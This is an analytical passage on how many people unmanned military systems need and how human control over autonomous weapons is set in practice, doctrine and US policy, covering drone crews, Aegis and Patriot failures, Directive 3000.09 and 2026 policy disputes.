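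The US Air Force once expected such savings very soon. *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047* (Deptula, 2009), a briefing, set out a plan for one pilot to fly up to four aircraft. Fifty patrols would have needed 570 pilots under the existing system, including 70 to fly aircraft to and from their areas. The briefing projected that this number would fall to 250 from 2012 and to 150 at some later date, once half the patrols flew automatically. In support, it cited a harbour where each crane had needed four operators before automation allowed one operator to run six cranes.

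Automation is easier in a harbour, where cranes move containers of standard sizes inside a fenced yard, than in aircraft flying over a war. The planned staffing savings for aircraft were not achieved on schedule. GAO still reported a ratio of 10 pilots per patrol in 2014, as did Norton in 2016.

Success would have reduced the total staff only slightly. At about 170 people each, 50 patrols employ some 8,500. Cutting the pilots from 570 to 250 would have removed 320 posts, or less than 4 per cent. Those posts were still worth cutting, because pilots are costly to recruit and keep.

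### Why watching now sets the number

In the strait, eight of the nine remaining seats are for people who operate sensors or handle what the sensors find. Even if the aircraft needed no pilot, the crew would still number about 38. Any larger saving has to come from using fewer people for watching and analysis.

An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that one continuous Global Hawk patrol took about 260 people, some 160 of them imagery analysts. He said the aircraft collects a tremendous amount of information, and turning it into something a commander can use takes a great deal of labour. Better sensors therefore tend to require more staff. Galdorisi quotes a professor at the US Air Force Academy who expected this, because every added sensor requires more capacity to process what it collects.

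Software that recognises boats can reverse the trend. On the earlier figures for the strait, one person can examine the vessels the software fails to identify if they make up 5 per cent of the traffic, but 20 per cent would need two people on duty at all times. Keeping one seat filled takes 4.8 people, so the better software saves about as many staff as removing the pilot from one aircraft.

Automation reduces staffing only if the force doesn't use the time saved to watch another area. Software can also create work by finding more than people found before. Ukraine's Avengers system, which searches video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, and people still validate the targets. At two minutes each, checking 12,000 items would take 400 hours a week, or 11 to 12 people working 35 hours each. At ten minutes each, it would take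 57 people. When a force decides how many minutes to allow for each check, it is therefore also deciding how many people it needs.

A different remedy, proposed in Armed Forces Journal in 2011, is to find a target with the fewest observations and resources and, in the long run, to reduce the number of vehicles that anyone has to control. In the strait, a few fixed radars ashore might track every vessel, with one aircraft sent out to look at the doubtful ones. Flying three fewer aircraft would save nine seats, or about 43 people, three times what pooling the pilots would save. The radars would need maintenance, and a commander would have to accept fewer live pictures.

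### Ukraine's shortage of soldiers

Ukraine has the strongest reasons of any country to replace people with machines. The Cipher Brief reports that when Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister, he disclosed that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and two million men of military age were evading mobilisation. The publication also reports that front-line units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some are at 30 per cent.

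In late 2025, armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days. Operators steered them from safe locations, and someone reloaded them every 48 hours. This goes against one of the explanations for the paradox, because the robots replaced infantry instead of just adding to them.

It is harder to tell whether the army needed fewer people altogether, because The Cipher Brief does not count the operators, mechanics and drivers who kept the robots working. Ukraine clearly reduced its soldiers' exposure to fire, which may matter more than the number of posts for an army that cannot replace its losses. When more soldiers survive, the army also has fewer replacements to recruit and train.

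Fedorov wants to take drone operators off the battlefield as well, first by letting them fly from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous. The first step would require about as many operators but could use their time better. A team in a dugout is idle when its sector is quiet, but an operator in a distant city could switch to a busier one, as American crews do. Flying remotely depends on radio links, which Russia tries to jam.

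### One operator and a swarm

A single person can direct far more than five machines by giving orders to groups. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied a swarm commander who directed about 100 aerial and ground robots through missions at an Army urban training site, during a field exercise run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the missions succeeded.

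This fits the fan-out formula. If one order takes a minute and sends off 20 robots, the interaction time is 3 seconds per robot. The method works when the robots can do the same job without individual attention, such as searching a row of buildings. It would help much less in the strait, where someone has to look at each doubtful boat. The figure of one person also leaves out the people who charged, launched and collected the robots.

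The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit using software from the company Swarmer needed a team of three for a typical combat mission with several drones, instead of nine. The saving looks real for that mission, but the figures come from the software's users and give little information about the workshop that prepares the drones. A unit as short of people as Ukraine's are would probably use the other six to fly more missions, so its total staff would not fall.

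### Ships with small crews

Navies have been cutting crews for longer, with some discouraging results. Between 2003 and 2012 the US Navy reduced the crews of many surface ships. Congress's auditors reported in 2017 that operating and support costs and maintenance backlogs had nevertheless risen for most types of ship, which officials attributed partly to the smaller crews. Sailors had been doing small repairs at sea that nobody had counted as a separate function, and with fewer sailors aboard, those repairs had to wait for a shipyard.

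Designers of the Navy's littoral combat ship, a small warship for coastal waters, planned for a core crew of 40, with contractors ashore doing much of the maintenance. After early experience at sea, the Navy added ten sailors.

Defiant, a 180-foot ship that DARPA christened in August 2025, takes the idea further by having no accommodation for a crew. Its designers could leave out bunks, galleys and corridors. This eliminates the work of keeping people alive at sea, rather than moving it ashore. But Defiant has to carry enough spare equipment to keep going when something breaks, and people in port still have to repair it when it returns.

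## Allowing for the culture of the people who will use the machine

Armed forces often pass over the cheapest person or machine able to do a job, partly because of culture, meaning what a service honours, whom it trusts and whom it promotes. An air force that honours flying may assign a qualified pilot to a drone that a sergeant or a computer could land equally well. The staffing figures so far don't account for this, because they assume the cheapest capable choice for each seat.

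Culture can speed up the adoption of machines as well as slow it. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021) gives an example of each. Before 1940, French officers doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out attacks, so the army planned to fight defensively even though its tanks were in many respects better than Germany's. Ireland's new army adopted British-style mechanisation that it could hardly afford, because it suited the army's ideal of a professional force.

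### How two services landed similar drones

In 2009 the US Air Force and the US Army had closely related drones but chose different kinds of people to fly them. The Air Force's Predator pilots were officers who had qualified on crewed aircraft, and they landed the drone by hand. The Army designed its version, later renamed the Gray Eagle, to land itself. The Register (2009) reported that the Army's operators were non-commissioned specialists who had never flown a conventional aircraft.

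Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) explains how the Army's automatic landing system works. Ground radar tracks the aircraft, and software controls its speed, pitch and roll to keep it on a set descent path. If a gust pushes the aircraft too far off the path, the software takes it around for another attempt. An executive at the company that made the Army's smaller Shadow drone said it had flown more than 100,000 missions with this system, and he could remember very few landing accidents that the system had caused.

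Predator pilots had a harder job. The general commanding the Air Force wing at Kandahar, in Afghanistan, said they flew by keyboard and saw the runway as if through a drinking straw. By the end of a mission, the aircraft was so light that it was hard to land in a crosswind.

John Young, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, criticised the Air Force for not copying the Army. By March 2009 the Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in serious accidents. The Pentagon attributed 36 per cent of the losses to human error, and 15 per cent of the accidents, or about ten aircraft, happened during landing. Even a perfect landing system would therefore have left about 55 losses.

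Air & Space Forces Magazine defended the Air Force, pointing out that no automatic landing system was available for the Predator and that the one on the larger Global Hawk was too heavy. The Pentagon had told the Air Force to get as much surveillance over the war zones as possible, which left less time for improvements. Commands sent from the United States reached the aircraft late, so the Air Force had also moved landing crews close to the runway, which reduced landing accidents.

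The Air Force probably did not object to automatic landing on principle, since it accepted it on the Global Hawk, its largest drone. Culture is a better explanation for whom it chose to fly drones. According to GAO, the service used only pilots of crewed aircraft until 2010, even though it was short of drone crews. It also had practical reasons, since drones share airspace with other aircraft and may fire missiles, but the Army trusted enlisted soldiers with similar work.

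Insisting on pilots of crewed aircraft is expensive. GAO reported in 2014 that basic training cost about $557,000 for a pilot of crewed aircraft and $65,000 for a specialist drone pilot. The strait patrol needs about 19 people to fill its four pilots' seats, so the requirement would add roughly $9 million in training costs at those prices.

### What the accident record can show

The Army's record is not much better than the Air Force's, which suggests that hand landing was not the main cause of the Air Force's losses. C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) reported 54 accidents involving the Army's Gray Eagle from 2011 to 2017, of which 35 were Class A, the most serious category. In 2017 there were 12 accidents in 77,389 flying hours, or 15.5 per 100,000. If the usual share of these were Class A, the rate of serious accidents was about 10 per 100,000 hours. The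 Air Force's large drones had a rate of 3.8 around 2011, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*.

These figures do not show that landing by hand is safer. The Gray Eagle was a newer aircraft, while engineers had been correcting the Predator's faults since the 1990s. Engine problems seem to have caused at least 11 of the Gray Eagle's 35 serious accidents. Seven more involved lost radio links, and three aircraft flew into mountains. Whether an accident counts as Class A also depends on the aircraft's price. The much cheaper Shadow had 271 accidents, but only one did enough damage to qualify.

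Both services also trained their crews too little. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017) found that 61 of 73 Army drone units had flown less than half the minimum training hours in fiscal year 2015, and Army officials said that poor training had contributed to accidents. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that only 35 per cent of pilots in a sample from seven Air Force units had completed the training for all their missions. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of an operator's rank or background from the effect of too little practice.

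Automatic landing did not eliminate human error. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021), an article from the Army's safety centre, attributes 41 per cent of Gray Eagle accidents over five years to human error. That is close to the 36 per cent for lost Predators, though the Army figure includes less serious accidents. Some of the Army's errors were made in setting up the automation. In one case, an operator failed to load terrain data into the control station, and the aircraft flew into the ground.

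Estimates of the share of accidents caused by human error also vary with the period and the investigator. An officer who studied Predator accidents for a doctorate attributed 71 per cent of those from 2003 to 2006 to human error and blamed rushed training, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If a pilot with a keyboard and a narrow camera view crashes in a crosswind, investigators may disagree about whether to call it pilot error or bad design.

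### Whom the service promotes

Operators notice how a service treats those who work with its machines. Live Science's *US Air Force Facing Drone Pilot Shortage, Study Finds* reported that drone pilots were promoted to major at a rate 13 per cent lower than their peers, and quit or burned out at three times the rate of other pilots. The study's author thought a lack of recognition was partly to blame. The shortage of drone pilots also made promotion harder, because overworked pilots missed the courses they needed for it.

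In 2010 the Air Force created a separate career for officers who fly only drones. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) reports that drone pilots' promotion rates had been similar to those of other pilots since 2013. Officials explained this by saying the new career had produced stronger candidates. The timing fits that explanation, but it comes from the service that made the policy.

The Air Force announced in 2015 that enlisted personnel would fly the Global Hawk (*The Air Force Risks a Drone Pilot Shortage, GAO Finds*, 2020). So it first relaxed its rule against enlisted pilots for an aircraft that carried no missiles and landed itself.

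The Army avoided the recruitment problem, filling all its drone operator posts from 2012 to 2015. In March 2016 the Air Force was about 200 drone pilots short, and 37 per cent of those it had were pilots of crewed aircraft on temporary assignment. Using enlisted operators gave the Army enough people, but it still had to find time to train them.

### What people in uniform say about trust

Macdonald and Schneider (2019) surveyed US personnel who direct air strikes from the ground and found that they consistently preferred crewed to unmanned aircraft for strikes supporting ground troops. Neads and colleagues interpret this preference as a deep lack of trust in machines that have no "skin in the game" and no emotional obligation to the troops below.

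But people flew those unmanned aircraft remotely at the time. The controllers may have distrusted a distant crew as much as a machine, so their answers are weak evidence of attitudes towards software that makes its own decisions. Neads and colleagues also cite surveys in which US military personnel opposed lethal autonomous weapons more strongly than the public did.

The West Point cadets were more willing to follow an adviser described as thoroughly tested, which suggests that future officers' trust is conditional. But the cadets were students identifying aircraft on a screen, and officers with troops to protect might behave differently.

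For the Australian study, Neads and colleagues interviewed 17 serving army officers, from major to major general, and one civilian expert. The officers liked the idea that machines could give a small army more fighting power, but they were much less comfortable with machines replacing soldiers in the army's core work. Their army honours close combat on foot, and combat is one of the jobs that robots might take over.

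This preference influenced how the army described its trials of armoured personnel carriers that could drive without a crew. It presented the two freed seats as room for eight attacking infantry soldiers instead of six. A service with different values might have presented the same vehicles as a way to send two fewer people into danger.

The officers' pride in doing the job well made them more willing to use the machines. One cavalry officer said he was excited by what technology could do rather than by the technology itself. Seventeen interviews can show the range of opinion in an army, but not how common each view is.

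### What rank does the machine hold?

A Royal Navy blogger suggests a way to discuss these questions in terms sailors already use. Wavell Room's *How to “Unman” the Royal Navy* describes how crews used to divide the work on radar contacts. An able seaman plotted them, a leading hand assessed them, a petty officer classified them and a warfare officer acted on them within delegated limits. The blogger therefore asks what rank and authority the navy is granting an autonomous system. Applied to the strait patrol, the question gives this result:

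| Rank | Patrol function | Who does it in the provisional allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Able seaman | Find vessels | Machine |
| Leading hand | Compare a vessel with known types | Shared |
| Petty officer | Label a vessel routine or suspect | Shared; the software settles the clear cases |
| Warfare officer | Set the patrol area, report a suspect vessel, attack | A person decides |

The comparison can reveal authority that a force has delegated without noticing. If the software leaves 5 per cent of the day's 1,000 vessels unidentified, it classifies the other 950 without anyone checking its work. For those 950 it has a petty officer's authority, though the crew may think of it as an able seaman who points things out.

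Some functions don't fit the scale. On a crewed warship the officer of the watch is responsible for avoiding collisions, but the patrol aircraft must avoid them by itself. Rank also implies broad competence and responsibility for mistakes. A petty officer who classifies boats well can probably also tell when the radar is faulty, and will be held responsible for an error. Software may only be able to classify boats, and it can't be held responsible for mistakes, so a force should set the machine's rank separately for each function.

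Massie expects people to supervise machines less closely over time, just as a flying instructor gives a novice direct orders at first and then gradually relaxes. But unlike a student pilot, who keeps gaining experience, a trusted machine may need close supervision again as soon as its software is updated.

### Reluctance as an obstacle and as a safeguard

People who want to speed up automation often see users' reluctance as an obstacle, and there is good evidence that it is one. In 2014 GAO found that the Air Force had not considered whether enlisted personnel or civilians could fly its drones, even though it could not recruit enough officers. In a 2024 essay for Ares & Athena, a British Army research publication, Leo Blanken writes that the change from sail to steam upset sailors' traditions and hierarchies. He suggests that services may have to replace heroes such as "the ace" with new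 ones, perhaps modelled on an orchestra conductor.

But reluctant users may also know how a machine fails. Neads and colleagues describe a British Army exercise in which a new digital map showed some friendly units in the wrong place because the network could not carry updates fast enough. Staff officers began checking every position by radio, then went back to paper maps. A commander who dismissed this as old-fashioned would have been planning with wrong positions. Trusting a machine too much can be fatal, as when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

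The same person can have both motives. An infantry officer may fear for the regiment's future and still be right that a robot's batteries won't last the night. Recording when people object is therefore more useful than asking them why.

Suppose two watchkeepers each receive 440 recommendations from the patrol software, of which 40 are wrong. The first rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 40 of the right ones. The second rejects 10 of the wrong ones and 100 of the right ones. The sensitivity measure used earlier for watchkeepers shows how well each separates bad advice from good:

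- first watchkeeper: *d′* = *z*(0.75) − *z*(0.10) ≈ 1.96
- second watchkeeper: *d′* = *z*(0.25) − *z*(0.25) = 0

The first watchkeeper's reluctance is valuable because most of the advice they reject is bad. The second watchkeeper rejects a quarter of all advice regardless of its quality, which only slows the patrol down.

Another way to test why people object to a machine is to track how their objections change over time. If they object because of a fault, they should object less once engineers have fixed it and shown them the results. If they object because the machine threatens their careers, a better career path should reduce their objections even if the machine stays the same. Comparing experienced users with beginners is less reliable, because experienced users know the most about the machine's faults but may also have the most to lose.

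A fair test of the Air Force's and Army's methods would have used the same drone at the same base. It would have randomly assigned each landing to hand or automatic control, and to a crew of officers or enlisted operators. At a rate of 3.8 serious accidents per 100,000 hours, a trial of 10,000 hours would probably have none, so researchers would have to count hard landings and abandoned approaches instead.

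### What a planner can do

The Australian officers said that trust comes from practice, so the planner should involve future users well before the force buys the system. Sceptics are especially useful for designing the failures in a trial, because they have often thought about what could go wrong. The planner should not avoid difficult tests to protect users' confidence, as one Australian officer complained the army was doing with the security of its network.

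Officers in the same study said it was difficult to find a single clear week to train staff on a digital command system. An artillery officer said that nobody above captain would use it, because they had not been trained. In one headquarters, the staff kept working in the old way and used the system only to make slides for their commander, who believed the staff had adopted it. The planner should therefore add training hours to the staffing calculation and check how people use the machine when no senior officer is watching.

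The force should set out a career path for operators before the machine arrives. Patrol operators need a route to watch supervisor and beyond, and perhaps specialist pay, or the best people will leave for jobs that the service values more. Promotion boards should also give operators credit for rejecting the machine's bad advice. An operator who correctly dismisses a false alert prevents a wasted trip, but the board won't know unless somebody records it.

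## Writing the division into doctrine and policy

The same machine can run under very different rules. Suppose the software on the armed patrol aircraft can find a boat, choose to attack it and fire. Doctrine determines whether the force keeps an operator in the loop for firing, on the loop or out of it. To be useful, the written rule also has to cover who may change that setting, where, for how long and against which targets.

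Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone. The American company markets the drone as having an operator on the loop, because it can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must still decide whether to attack each target. The drone could be autonomous but is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous weapon, partly through standard operating procedure. Procedures are much easier to change than hardware, so a force that relies on them can quickly tighten or abandon its safeguard.

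### How Aegis captains decide in advance

Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles that protect US Navy cruisers and destroyers from air attack. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first US directive on autonomous weapons, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how crews use the system's four modes. In three, a person has to act before a missile leaves the ship. In the fourth, called Auto-Special, the system fires at anything that matches its instructions unless someone stops it.

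The ship's officers write those instructions, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each one specifies how the computer should treat a radar contact based on its speed, height, course and other characteristics. A ship can therefore fire automatically at fast missiles skimming the sea while a person still decides whether to fire at aircraft. Crews rehearse the statements against simulated attacks, and the captain approves them.

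A captain might want the automatic mode because approving each shot can take too long. A missile that appears 24 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 80 seconds. If five appear together and a person takes 15 seconds to approve each shot, the last approval comes after 75 seconds, when the fifth missile is 1.5 kilometres from the ship. The captain can decide more carefully the day before whether to use the automatic mode.

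Deciding in advance has its own weakness, because the captain has to foresee everything that might match the instructions.

### What went wrong with Patriot

The US Army's Patriot air defence system also has an automatic mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two coalition aircraft. On 23 March a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

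In the first case, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The British board of inquiry's findings, published in 2004, judged the software's criteria too broad because they covered such missiles in general rather than the particular threat from Iraq. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed, and the Patriot crew lacked the communications links that would have given them a wider picture. The crew approved the shot, but they had about a minute to decide, had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little basis for rejecting its classification.

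In Scharre's account of the second case, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire yet. In another mode the order would have been a harmless precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board reported that the batteries had faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If every sortie passed within range of a battery and the software misclassified one in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. If it misclassified one in 1,000, false targets would outnumber real ones by more than four to one. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to make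 that possible.

John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army over several decades, thought more control would achieve little without better operators. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argues that engineers automated the system without considering the job they were leaving to its crews. The Army then gave that job to inexperienced people and trained them mostly in drills, which taught them to operate the system but not to judge when it was wrong.

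According to Scharre, Aegis crews use automation to carry out their captain's intentions, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 deferred to the machine. This difference in attitude is plausible, but nobody has tested the two services against the same attack. An Aegis captain also has decades of experience and a large staff, while the decision about the Tornado fell to a junior officer with very little information.

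### The Vincennes and the claim that Aegis was wrong

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard the airliner. Writers often claim that Aegis misidentified the plane as an F-14 fighter.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not support this. The ship's data tapes showed that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing steadily after take-off and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was an F-14 and was descending towards them. The inquiry traced the F-14 label partly to a military transponder signal. An operator had probably left his equipment set to the area around the airport, where it picked up another aircraft on the ground.

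Kahn and colleagues also overstate what Aegis did when they say the combat system correctly identified the airliner. The system measured the aircraft's height, course and speed and displayed its codes, but people decided what kind of aircraft it was.

The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread accurate data. But it also recommended adding aircraft altitude to the ship's large screens. Without it there, operators had to read changing numbers on a small display during a gun battle.

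The captain of the Vincennes approved the launch himself, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner. No one can say whether automatic mode would have spared it, because that depends on the doctrine statements the ship would have used. For the armed patrol, a written rule should therefore cover what the operator must check as well as who must approve. It could require the operator to review the boat's course over the past ten minutes and a second person to read its identity signal. If the commander ever permits automatic fire, the permission should apply to a stated area and expire at a stated time, so that nobody has to remember to cancel it.

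### The US directive's definitions

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first published in November 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The department revised it in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to an official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The revision also created a working group to support senior officials' reviews (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

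The 2023 text, U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target:

| Category | Definition | The armed patrol aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | The operator chooses a boat and the aircraft attacks it |
| Autonomous | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | The aircraft chooses a boat and attacks it |
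| Operator-supervised autonomous, a type of autonomous weapon | As above, but an operator can step in and stop an attack before unacceptable damage occurs | The aircraft chooses and attacks while an operator watches |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided that the operator decides which targets to attack.

The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the force intends the weapon to do, while the UN expert group's draft definition depends on what a system can do. An aircraft that could choose boats by itself, but that the force intended to use only against boats chosen by an operator, might therefore be autonomous under the UN draft and semi-autonomous under the US definition.

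The phrase "specific target group" is also ambiguous. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts as one, but every vessel of a certain model does not. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that scatters before they arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. The same problem would arise if an operator selected five fast boats together and they split up among a fishing fleet. The aircraft would have to identify which boats the operator meant, which is very close to selecting targets itself.

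### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule is that designers must let the commanders and operators of these weapons exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate". The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting.

This flexibility makes sense because a ship facing five missiles needs different rules from an aircraft watching fishing boats. A rule strict enough for the aircraft could keep the ship from defending itself. But a standard that fits every situation is hard for an inspector to enforce, since two officers could examine the same weapon, reach opposite conclusions and both cite the directive.

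The text does include more concrete requirements. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Its display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and the forces must train operators to understand the weapon's limits.

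No provision of the directive requires a person to approve each attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without such approval, and it provides a way to get such a weapon authorised. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Defense Department official said the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. That may describe how American forces have behaved, but the directive does not require it, so the practice could end without an amendment.

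### Senior review and its exemptions

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. They must approve it again before the military fields it, except that the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. At both stages the officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the place of use requires a new review.

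Several kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the force intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking equipment, not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles in the same manner, by striking equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

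The second exemption describes the work of Aegis and Patriot. It is understandable because people have the least time to respond in those cases. But an aircraft seems to count as equipment even with a pilot aboard, and both aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 had people in them. The exemption therefore limits what the weapon may aim at but does not rule out accidental deaths.

The directive does not cover the unarmed patrol aircraft. The armed one would need no senior review if an operator selected every boat and the aircraft had no autonomous mode. If the force added a mode that let the aircraft choose boats by itself, the force would need both approvals, even if it planned to use that mode only in an emergency. However, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

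*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, identifies a different gap. People still apply the directive mainly to the drone or missile that strikes, although separate software may combine the sensor data, pick the targets and assign the weapons. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

That would close part of the gap. Software that only recommends targets would remain outside the definition because a person still approves each one. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 were worried about this arrangement, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told lawmakers that the "approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Joseph Chapa, a former officer,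 suggested asking how a system fails in a particular setting and whether investigators can reconstruct its decisions afterwards, questions that apply whether the software fires or only advises.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine and the order for a new directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

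The chapter describes possible future developments and does not authorise any particular weapon. The document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. How much that assurance covers depends on which decisions count as critical, because a human who monitors actions a machine initiates is on the loop rather than in it.

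President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It orders the defence secretary to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. The patrol aircraft would meet that definition if an operator could watch and recall it, even if the operator did not approve any of its shots.

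Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent attacks on its own troops and on civilians in countries that host American bases. He suggested that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack so that the host country would restrict American access. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first, but also thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law.

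The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No public source shows that the department has issued the new directive, and two weeks later Military Times still described the 2023 version as in force. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a directive without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new one is published, the 2023 directive is the best available guide to American policy.

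A new text would also need people to apply it. In October, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covered a GAO survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts, and the department will struggle to enforce its rules without enough people to explain them. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so it cannot show how common these problems are.

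### The bills in Congress

Congress may settle part of the question by law. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and the department would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

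These provisions are more specific than the directive. Records would let investigators reconstruct an attack, and a register of near misses would provide evidence before anyone is killed. But the bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require approval of each shot. It gives much of the testing oversight to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version calls for the department to update its own policy and leaves it more discretion.

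Neither version is law. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate lacked the votes to begin debating its own, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in November. Staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate language is largely based, would then be in line to chair the committee that drafts the Senate's next version, so the provisions could return.

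### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a command to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for all the services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command does not yet exist. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial capability and early January for choosing a commander.

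The president can create a command under existing law. The commander would need Senate confirmation, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate bill proposes a similar command with narrower purchasing powers, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes congressional support as uncertain.

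A single command could help with the problems seen with Patriot and Aegis by giving the services common training and a shared record of failures. It could also weaken the check on new weapons. The mission quoted in the memo is about building unmanned systems rapidly, at scale and at low cost. If the organisation responsible for those aims also writes the doctrine, it has an incentive to treat human approval as a delay. Keeping senior review outside the command would reduce that risk.

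### The dispute with AI suppliers

Suppliers have tried to settle part of the division by contract. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the department accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, which supplied AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, refused to remove terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Liang writes that the Pentagon responded in February and March with unprecedented coercive actions against the company. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

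The June memorandum adopts the government's position, directing agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, where the law allows, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for the use of force, while a company does not, and that armed forces cannot rely on a tool that its supplier might switch off during a war. Suppliers argue that the company that trained a model may know better than the buyer where it fails, and that "any lawful use" is a weak limit when no law requires human approval of an attack.

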